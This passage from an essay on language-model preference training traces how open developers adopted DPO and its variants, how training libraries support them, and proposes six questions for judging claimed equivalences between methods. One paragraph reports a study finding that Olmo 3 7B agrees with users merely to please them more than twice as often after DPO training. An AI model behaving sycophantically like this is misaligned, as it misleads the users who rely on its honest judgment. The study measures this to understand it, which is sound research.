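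The table continues this history to October 2026, using the technical reports *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), *Olmo 3* (2025), *Ministral 3* (2026), *Thomson* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The entries for LFM2 and Nemotron 3 come from a lecture by Lambert, who lists the methods but not the developers' reasons. He also lists SmolLM3 as a DPO model, but Hugging Face, which built it, reported using APO, a variant of DPO. RL stands for reinforcement learning.

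| Date | Model | Preference method | Place in training | Reason or purpose given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3 | DPO plus a fine-tuning loss | after fine-tuning | less compute and better results than PPO |
| Nov 2024 | Tülu 3 | length-normalized DPO | before RL | cheaper than PPO, with similar results |
| Jan 2025 | OLMo 2 | DPO | before RL | adapts Tülu 3's recipe |
| Jul 2025 | SmolLM3 | APO | after fine-tuning | more stable, better in internal tests |
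| Nov 2025 | LFM2 | length-normalized DPO | before RL | — |
| Nov 2025 | Olmo 3 | DPO | before RL | RL then brings larger gains |
| Dec 2025 | Nemotron 3 | DPO combined with BCO | one offline stage | — |
| Jan 2026 | Ministral 3 | online DPO | after RL | match user preferences, polish conversation |
| Aug 2026 | Thomson | DPO with some fine-tuning | before RL | a cheaper start for RL |
| Oct 2026 | Apertus 1.5 | DPO | after RL | preference alignment |

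The table includes only models with a documented stage of DPO or a close relative, so it can't show how common DPO is.

All three models from 2026 combine DPO with reinforcement learning, but in different orders. Thomson's developers skipped a separate fine-tuning stage and ran DPO twice before reinforcement learning, first on a broad mixture of tasks and then on long research tasks with tools. Olmo 3's developers also ran DPO first, because they found that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. The developers of Ministral 3's reasoning models and Apertus 1.5 ran DPO after reinforcement learning. Both orders can make sense, since DPO can prepare a model for reinforcement learning or adjust its behaviour afterwards.

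Ministral 3's version of DPO differs greatly from the original, which became known for making both sampling and reward models unnecessary. Ministral 3's developers sample answers from the model itself, remove the reasoning and have a reward model score what remains. Nemotron 3's developers also used a reward model to score their data. Both teams kept DPO's loss but gave up part of its simplification. The reasons in the table do not include the fact that DPO and RLHF share an optimum.

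Other developers stopped using DPO. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 (2024) with DPO followed by GRPO. For Qwen3 (2025), it used reinforcement learning without a DPO stage and scored open-ended answers with a reward model fitted to human preferences, which is closer to the RLHF pipeline that DPO was meant to replace. Developers also moved away from PPO. Ai2 used it for the smaller OLMo 2 models but switched to GRPO for the largest, whose training no longer needed a reward model. Ai2 also released a version of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, as *Represented but misread* (2026) describes.

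IPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO don't appear in the table as complete methods, although parts of some variants do. Tülu 3 and LFM2 use length normalization, the single addition that helped DPO most in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Developers seem to borrow a useful part of a variant more readily than they replace DPO with the whole method. This is reasonable, because the best-tuned pairwise losses performed about equally well in the controlled comparisons.

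Developers do not always follow those comparisons. Llama 3 and Thomson both combine DPO with supervised fine-tuning, although researchers found that adding it to the preference stage hurt the performance of models that were already fine-tuned. Thomson's developers had a reason to include it, because the model had no separate fine-tuning stage and still had to learn to follow instructions and format its answers. Meta had already fine-tuned Llama 3, so its choice conflicts more directly with the later experiments. Scale or data could explain the conflict, since Meta was training models of up to 405 billion parameters.

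### Support in training libraries

Many developers outside the largest companies train models with TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports that the library is downloaded three million times a month and covers more than 75 training methods. The library divides these methods into stable and experimental. Hugging Face's *Experimental* page warns that experimental code may change or disappear in any release, and advises against relying on it in production.

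Several preference methods lost their stable status before version 1.0. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, BCO moved to the experimental section in version 0.25, and ORPO, CPO, KTO, PPO, online DPO, XPO and Nash-MD followed in version 0.26. (CPO here means Contrastive Preference Optimization, not the constrained method of Yang and colleagues.) KTO was still experimental in a June 2026 copy of the *TRL* documentation but was back on the stable list by August.

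| Status in August 2026 | Methods |
|---|---|
| Stable trainers | DPO, KTO, GRPO, RLOO |
| Settings within the DPO trainer | IPO, SLiC's hinge loss, APO, NCA, BCO, SPPO, length normalization and others |
| Experimental trainers | ORPO, CPO, BCO, PPO, online DPO, XPO, Nash-MD |

BCO appears twice because its separate trainer handles unpaired answers. Hugging Face removed three trainers outright in version 0.24, but none was for a preference loss discussed here. Two of them, AlignProp and DDPO, were for image generators.

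Some methods become stable because many people use them, and others because their code takes little work to maintain. Hugging Face notes that large parts of the RLOO and GRPO code are the same almost line for line, so supporting RLOO as well as GRPO takes little extra work. The similarity is better evidence of easy maintenance than of similar results, because the two methods have different expected gradients when rewards are graded.

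A method's status in TRL is therefore a poor guide to whether developers of released models use it. Mistral chose online DPO for Ministral 3 even though it is experimental in TRL, while no model in the table uses IPO, which is a setting in a stable trainer.

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation lists 15 values for the setting that selects the loss, including one for a loss that language models helped discover. A user can switch from DPO to IPO by editing one word. For some of these values, changing the setting amounts to changing the link function, which Tang and colleagues treated as a free choice within one general loss. Writing this code didn't require their proof that the losses form a family, but both rely on the fact that these losses need the same four log-probabilities and differ only in how they use them.

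A setting named after a paper may not implement the whole method. The SPPO setting, for example, replaces estimated win rates with 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the other. The length-normalized setting is credited to SimPO, but the published version of SimPO also removes the reference policy and adds a fixed margin. Someone who gets a poor result from one of these settings may not have tested the full published method.

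Hugging Face compared TRL with eight other training libraries in March 2026. Five of the nine supported preference losses. All five included DPO, which was the only preference loss in OpenRLHF and torchtune. Six libraries supported GRPO or something close to it. The newer libraries built for large-scale reinforcement learning, such as veRL and PRIME-RL, had no preference losses, which fits Qwen's change of direction.

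These libraries' decisions to support DPO were not independent. LLaMA-Factory gets its preference methods from TRL. According to PyTorch's *DPOLoss* page, torchtune's version follows TRL's code, and the chip company Cerebras credits the same file for its own version. A choice Hugging Face makes in TRL can therefore reach people who don't use TRL directly.

### Why DPO spread

Lambert saw DPO's rise firsthand through his work on Tülu 3, Olmo and TRL, which he co-wrote. He therefore has direct knowledge of open models, but not of how closed laboratories train theirs. He says DPO lowered the barrier to experimenting because it needs less compute and its code is easier to write and get working.

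Lower cost is the reason for adopting DPO that has the strongest support in the developers' own documents. The Llama 3, Tülu 3 and Thomson teams, at three different organizations, all cited it. The Llama 3 and Tülu 3 teams compared DPO with PPO, while Thomson's developers used DPO to reduce the amount of reinforcement learning they needed. DPO's low cost can therefore matter even to a team that has decided to use reinforcement learning.

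The evidence for simpler code comes mainly from Lambert. DPO's loss takes four lines of code, and training requires no sampling. Developers can also compute the reference policy's probabilities once and store them, which he says roughly halves peak memory use. But DPO was still not easy to use at first, partly because it works best with surprisingly low learning rates. A recipe that works for one model also may not work for another. The OLMo 2 team needed much higher learning rates than Tülu 3's recipe used for Llama 3.1, and tried five learning rates for DPO on their largest model.

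The evidence that DPO spread because it gave better results is stronger when the alternative is supervised fine-tuning alone than when it is reinforcement learning. In 2023 most open models had only had supervised fine-tuning, and adding DPO improved them, as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made widely known that autumn. Meta also preferred DPO's results to those of PPO, a reinforcement learning method, but Lambert concludes from several controlled studies that DPO is "a hair behind". He now thinks developers can get a solid model with DPO but need other methods to get the best one. He thinks DPO works well for models like Olmo, which are trained on the outputs of many other models, and that most laboratories now have the engineers to use methods that can produce better results.

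Availability in libraries probably helped DPO, but it can't fully explain why developers adopted it. TRL, torchtune and Cerebras's software have all offered IPO as an alternative setting for the same loss. In April 2026 BrownianNotion, a contributor to the training tool Axolotl, noted that Axolotl users seemed able to select only two of TRL's settings, DPO's original loss and IPO. If availability were enough, at least a few of the models above should use IPO. Adoption also affects availability, since Hugging Face keeps methods stable partly because people use them.

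Default status might affect adoption more than availability does. DPO's original loss is the default in TRL, torchtune and Cerebras's software, and users satisfied with the result have no reason to try another. Default status is therefore weak evidence of merit, and the original loss may have become the default simply because it came first.

Some imitation is easy to document. OLMo 2's developers started from the same institute's Tülu 3 recipe. Von Werra, Belkada and colleagues started TRL in 2020, and a later version of its introduction presented DPO as the algorithm behind Llama 3, which would encourage readers to copy Meta's choice. But similar recipes do not prove copying. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 both use preference pairs in which a large Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer. Lambert says the two teams arrived at this pairing independently.

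In a 2025 version of his book, Lambert attributed the failure of SLiC-HF, DPO's little-used predecessor, to "a combination of luck and effectiveness". He later changed this to an unspecified "combination of factors". The change seems right, since one case isn't enough to tell whether a method failed because of its quality, its timing or how it was presented.

### Influence that technical reports miss

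OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish few details of their preference training, so the table leaves out the strongest models. Lambert thinks DPO is uncommon at the frontier, but he presents his explanations for this as hypotheses. Developers who publish their recipes often have smaller budgets than the leading laboratories, so cost may influence their choices more. The table could therefore exaggerate both DPO's popularity and the importance of its low cost.

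Usage figures for libraries have a similar weakness. According to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection* page, TRL sends an anonymous report each time someone starts a trainer, and the maintainers use these reports to decide what to support. A student following the tutorial with a 0.6-billion-parameter model counts as much as a company training a product. Measures of popularity can also disagree. In Hugging Face's comparison, TRL had more than a hundred times as many monthly downloads as LLaMA-Factory, but LLaMA-Factory had almost four times as many GitHub stars.

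A widely adopted method can still have unwelcome effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks how often Olmo 3 7B agrees with users merely to please them. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high after reinforcement learning. With the same loss, training only on pairs from the large and small Qwen3 models produced more of this behaviour than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged. Outsiders could find this because Ai2 releases a copy of the model after each stage, which few developers do.

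Because data matters, a theoretical result can also change practice without changing the name of the method. If the paper by Gopalan and colleagues persuaded a developer to change the mix of comparisons, the developer would still call the method "DPO" in its technical report. Mistral's use of online DPO is consistent with the experiments of Swamy and colleagues, but its stated purpose was to match user preferences, so it would be wrong to credit the paper with the decision.

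Some of the most useful equivalence results may leave no record of their influence, because technical reports describe the methods that teams used and only occasionally those they skipped because of a proof. For example, a developer who learns that linear SPIN has the same expected gradient as supervised fine-tuning can skip linear SPIN and the sampling it requires.

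## Criteria for judging a new result, applied to five cases

Adoption can't be the only test of a result, because a proof that lets people skip a method may leave no record of its influence. The other kinds of evidence have gaps too, and the six questions below are one way to combine all of this evidence. The questions are a proposal, not an established standard, and nobody has tested whether readers who use them reach the same verdicts.

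### Six questions and their checks

| Question | Check | Rough cost | Pass | Fail | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sameness:** in what sense are the methods the same, and under which conditions? | Write out both published losses and compare values, gradients and optima for two or three answers | an hour to a day | the stated sense holds under the stated conditions | one counterexample within those conditions | the claim is too vague to test |
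| **Earlier sources:** was the content available before, in any field? | Search for the formula under other names and ask a specialist in a neighbouring field | a day or two | a search outside the field finds nothing | someone names an earlier source with the same content | nobody has searched outside the field |
| **New ability:** what can people now predict, explain or do? | Write down one example, then try to reach it without the result | a few hours, plus any experiment | the example depends on the result | known facts already lead to it | nobody has worked out an example |
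| **Equal tuning:** does the claimed gain survive? | Give both methods the same data, starting model, number of settings and seeds | dozens of training runs | the gain is more than twice its standard error | a precise test finds no gain | no fair comparison exists, or it is too noisy |
| **Outside reproduction:** has an outsider obtained the result? | Look for a team with no shared authors, ideally using another model family | an hour to search, days or weeks to attempt | the main result holds | a sound attempt contradicts it | no attempt has turned up |
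| **Changed practice:** did others change what they do, beyond citing it? | Read technical reports, release notes and later experiments for stated reasons | a day, at least a year after publication | an outsider gives the result as a reason for a change | people who could use it considered it and carried on as before | it is too early, or the records are private |

The time and compute estimates are for one researcher with a few GPUs. Equal tuning takes by far the most compute. With six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each loss, comparing two losses takes 48 training runs, or 144 with three seeds. It makes sense to check first whether the losses are the same, because an hour of algebra may show that those runs are unnecessary.

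The answers lead to separate verdicts on practice (whether people can train better models or train models with less work) and understanding (whether they can predict or explain something they could not before). If the mathematics already appeared in earlier sources, someone else deserves credit for it, but the result may still be useful.

Adding up the answers would be a mistake. A copy of DPO published under a new name would meet the criteria for sameness and outside reproduction, and perhaps the one for changed practice if nobody noticed it was a copy. A correct new prediction that nobody had tested yet could easily meet fewer criteria. And if a false theorem inspires a widely used method, the theorem is still false.

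### Answers for the five cases

The table gives the answers as of late 2026.

| | DPO | Opal: SPPO is DPO | GRPO is secretly DPO | Swamy and colleagues | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sameness | pass, for the ideal optimum | fail | pass in a loose sense | pass, with conditions | does not apply |
| Earlier sources | old parts, new combination | does not apply | partly available | partly available | partly available |
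| New ability | pass | fail | partial | pass | pass |
| Equal tuning | pass against fine-tuning alone, fail against online training | unknown | partial | pass | pass |
| Outside reproduction | pass | fail | unknown | pass for the gap, disputed for its cause | unknown |
| Changed practice | pass | no sign of it | weak | pass in research, unknown in products | unknown |

DPO also has earlier sources outside physics and economics. Swamy and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Degrave and colleagues, alongside the DPO paper, for the link between a policy and a reward built from its log-probabilities. They still consider the inversion, which expresses a reward through its optimal policy, perhaps the "most ingenious insight" in DPO. DPO clearly added a new ability, since developers could now train on comparisons without a reward model or sampling.

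Opal's claim about SPPO is the simplest case. Gaikwad concludes that switching from DPO to SPPO "does not change the optimization target", but SPPO's published loss changes when both implicit rewards fall by the same amount, and DPO's does not. This difference matters for *S-SPPO*, a later method presented at ICML 2026. The paper reports that SPPO's automatic judge often strongly prefers one of two answers that mean the same thing, so S-SPPO makes the judge declare a tie. In SPPO, a tie trains the model to keep the probability of each answer unchanged. In DPO, a 50–50 label only sets the difference between the implicit rewards to zero, so both answers could become less likely.

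Outsiders still treat SPPO as a separate method. A community-written *Recipe* for the verl training library implements it separately and repeats the claim that it can outperform iterative DPO. This is weak evidence against Opal's verdict, because the contributors may not have known about the verdict. The failure also concerns only one of the paper's claims.

The claim that GRPO is secretly DPO meets the sameness criterion only in the sense that both gradients make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* lists conditions for its version of the result, including binary rewards and no clipping. Part of the content was already available. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar contrast between correct and incorrect answers and credits the idea of separating them to three papers from 2025, at least one of which came out before the paper by Wu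 and colleagues.

Statistics offers a much older source. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies GRPO's gradient as a U-statistic, a type of average that Wassily Hoeffding studied in 1948. A U-statistic of this kind applies one formula to every pair in a sample and averages the results. Let $r_i$ be the reward of answer $i$, $s_i$ the gradient of its log-probability, and $\bar r_{-i}$ the average reward of the other answers in a group of $G$. Without GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, and up to a constant factor, the update is

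$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r_{-i})\,s_i \;=\; \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j} \tfrac12\,(r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j).$$

With binary rewards, each term on the right is exactly GRPO's update for a group of two. A group of 16 answers averages this update over 120 pairs, whereas eight groups of two also use 16 answers but compare only eight pairs.

The formula therefore predicts that groups of two can work, without any mention of DPO. It also helps to show when they are a good choice. Suppose a developer can afford $N$ answers per update. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides the error of the gradient into three parts:

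$$\frac{c_1 G}{N} + \frac{c_2}{N} + \frac{c_3}{N(G-1)}.$$

Larger groups leave room for fewer prompts, which increases the first part. Smaller groups make the comparisons within each prompt noisier, which increases the last. The total is lowest at $G = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$, which gives a rule for choosing the group size that the comparison with DPO does not. Groups of two answers are best when $c_1$ and $c_3$ are equal, and groups of eight are best when $c_3$ is 49 times as large as $c_1$.

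Wu and colleagues' experiments support the claim that groups of two need little compute, but they also show a small, fairly consistent loss of accuracy. Groups of two had lower average accuracy than groups of sixteen in 19 of 25 combinations of model, training data and mathematics benchmark, including all 15 with models of 1.5 billion parameters. The paper reports that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen, but that figure includes what the models could do before training. Training with groups of two achieved about 94% of the improvement in average accuracy that training with groups of sixteen did.

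Difficult prompts are another concern for groups of two. If a model solves a prompt 5% of the time, a group of two contains one correct and one incorrect answer only 9.5% of the time. The other groups give no training signal. Wu and colleagues reply that groups of two explore about as well as groups of sixteen when both methods generate the same number of answers. They are right, because eight groups of two have a 55% chance of including a useful one, and a group of sixteen has a 56% chance of being useful. But their main experiment doesn't test this reply, since it generated only 150,000 answers for groups of two and 1.2 million for groups of sixteen. In a longer run, groups of two outperformed groups of sixteen in less time once the program replaced the useless groups.

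It is unknown whether independent researchers have repeated the comparison with groups of sixteen. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with groups of two, four and eight, and the objective was least stable with groups of two. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the gradient has only about two main directions at each of these sizes, which fits the contrastive view, though larger groups still learned faster.

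There is also little evidence that the result changed practice. Fireworks AI, a company that sells model training, cites Wu and colleagues in a blog post arguing that repeated rounds of DPO on fresh answers can be as powerful as reinforcement learning. The post shows interest in the result, but it doesn't show that the company's customers changed what they do.

The theorems of Swamy and colleagues rest on a textbook fact about maximum likelihood. Their explanation of the online advantage extends Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 argument that a reward can be simpler than the policy it leads to. The new ability came from combining the theorems with experiments, because the failed prediction gave Swamy and colleagues a list of conditions to test. Their explanation also predicts a larger gap on tasks that need long planning, such as work by AI agents, which they leave for others to test.

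Gorbatovski and colleagues note that research on search ranking had already found pairwise losses more reliable than pointwise ones. They tested whether the pattern they saw in Llama models held in Mistral 7B, and every pairwise method beat every pointwise method on all three measures. The Mistral result is stronger evidence than their original permutation test because they had settled on the grouping before testing Mistral.

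Their comparison also has a practical use that doesn't depend on the explanation. Using only 5–10% of the supervised fine-tuning data, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000 conversations, gave at least 95% of the full set's final score. A developer could therefore use less fine-tuning data, as well as do less testing of new losses. It is unknown whether anyone has acted on either finding.

### Verdicts at publication and in late 2026

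| Case | Practice, at publication | Practice, late 2026 | Understanding, at publication | Understanding, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | promising | large effect | advance | advance, with a narrower equivalence |
| SPPO is DPO | no benefit | no benefit | false | false |
| GRPO is secretly DPO | promising | promising, but unconfirmed | modest | modest, and less dependent on DPO |
| Swamy and colleagues | unknown | unknown | advance | advance, with a disputed explanation |
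| Gorbatovski and colleagues | useful | useful, adoption unknown | modest | modest |

The verdict on whether DPO changed practice shifted the most, partly because DPO is the oldest of the five cases. In May 2023 nobody outside the team had reproduced it, and many people then struggled for months to make it work. SLiC-HF appeared earlier that month, and a careful reader would have marked both methods "unknown" on outside reproduction and changed practice. That reader could not have predicted from these two criteria which method would spread. Choosing DPO as a test case after it succeeded makes almost any set of criteria look good.

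Anyone could have reached the SPPO verdict on the first day by comparing the two published losses. For GRPO, a reader who knew about U-statistics could have seen in October 2025 that the prediction didn't require DPO, but most others had to wait for the papers of 2026. A verdict dated to publication should therefore use what a reader could have found out then, even if few readers did.

### Where the questions can mislead

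A result may be recognized only long after it is published. Someone checking in 1950 whether Zermelo's 1929 model for rating chess players had changed practice would have found little evidence that it had. A reader who looks only at changed practice would therefore miss the result, even after waiting ten years. Judging what a result makes possible separately from whether it has changed practice reduces this problem, because a reader could already have seen that the model made it possible to rate players who had never met.

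**Results useful mainly for teaching.** A re-derivation can fail the criteria of earlier sources and new ability and still help many students. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) turns the GRPO result into a study question and usefully warns that groups of two work best when the model solves 30–70% of its attempts. But the guide's answer mistakenly claims that generating an eighth as many responses makes training about four times faster because generation takes 60% of the time. If only generation took less time, training would take 47.5% as long, which is about twice as fast. Wu and colleagues measured a larger saving, but a student could not derive it from the guide's explanation.

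If a result counted as an advance whenever it helped students do something new, every clear textbook would count too, so teaching value needs a separate test. A teacher could explain GRPO to one class through DPO and to another through the ordinary reward baseline, then ask both classes what happens when each group has two attempts and the model solves 5% of its attempts.

**Negative results.** The question about equal tuning applies to papers that claim a gain. Some useful papers find no difference, and their readers need to ask how large a difference the experiment could have missed. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' summarization test, which used 500 summaries per method, a difference between two methods would have to reach about 3.5 points to stand out from chance, assuming the methods' results are independent. The test is therefore evidence against a large difference but not a small one.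 Reliably detecting a one-point difference would take at least 6,000 summaries per method.

**Unifications that end duplicated work.** The benefit of a good unification may be the duplicate papers and experiments it prevents, and the best available check is to estimate in advance how much work it will save. If two losses are identical, a team that would have tuned both saves 24 training runs with the search described above. If the methods share only an ideal optimum, the team may still need those runs, because real training can lead to different policies. The more work a team plans to skip, the stronger the equivalence it needs. A team that relied on Opal's conclusion would avoid testing SPPO but might miss a method that suits its data better.

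### Earlier proposals

Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticized four habits in machine learning papers in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018):

- presenting speculation as explanation
- failing to identify where an empirical gain comes from
- using mathematics to impress instead of to clarify
- using technical or suggestive words misleadingly

Lipton and Steinhardt's concerns overlap with the questions about sameness, new ability and equal tuning. But they focused mainly on how researchers write and support their claims, and good scholarship doesn't guarantee a new result. A paper could avoid all four habits and still re-derive a formula from 1957. DPO is a conceptual advance even though "Secretly" in its subtitle is a good example of suggestive wording.

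Lipton and Steinhardt also offer a better way to judge papers with negative results than checking only for gains. They argue that reviewers should prefer a paper with one simple idea that works and two negative results to a paper that gets the same improvement by combining three ideas without testing them separately. Readers of the first paper learn which idea to use.

Gaikwad's recipe is narrower and more exact. It sets out Opal's procedure as steps a researcher can follow by hand. But it omits Opal's condition on the link function, so IPO can pass the recipe without meeting it.

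A more serious difference is that Gaikwad requires a method to break at least one of his three conditions to have "substantive algorithmic novelty." He classifies DPO as satisfying all three, so by this standard it was not substantively new as an algorithm, although it let developers drop a stage of training. His recipe is a useful first test of whether methods are the same, provided the researcher starts from the full published loss. It can't replace searching for earlier sources or checking what people can now do.

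### Where careful readers could still disagree

Readers who agree on all the facts about the GRPO result could still answer the question about new ability differently. The DPO comparison led Wu and colleagues to try groups of two, and some readers might give it credit for that, while others might give it little because the ordinary theory of reward baselines leads to the same experiment. The second view fits the check in the table, which is whether someone could reach the example without the result. A historian of the field could reasonably prefer the first view, because an idea available to everyone is of little use until someone acts on it.

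They could also disagree about Swamy and colleagues' paper. Researchers already knew that online training often did better than offline training, and the DPO paper had already linked DPO to RLHF. A sceptic could say that the paper's contribution came mostly from its experiments, and that the theorems only restated a known equivalence more carefully. A defender could reply that the careful statement made the gap between online and offline training puzzling, because it ruled out explanations based on the amount of data or how much of the answer space it covered. They could make progress by asking which experiments someone would have run without the theorems. The test with two-word summaries, for example, follows from the idea that checking is easier than writing, and a researcher could have had that idea without any proof of equivalence.

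For DPO, the disagreement is about how much an earlier source must match to count as a precedent. A reader who compares individual formulas will find all of them in older work, but one who looks for a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons, with a reward defined relative to a reference policy, may find no earlier example. Either reader can honestly record their answer if they state what they compared.
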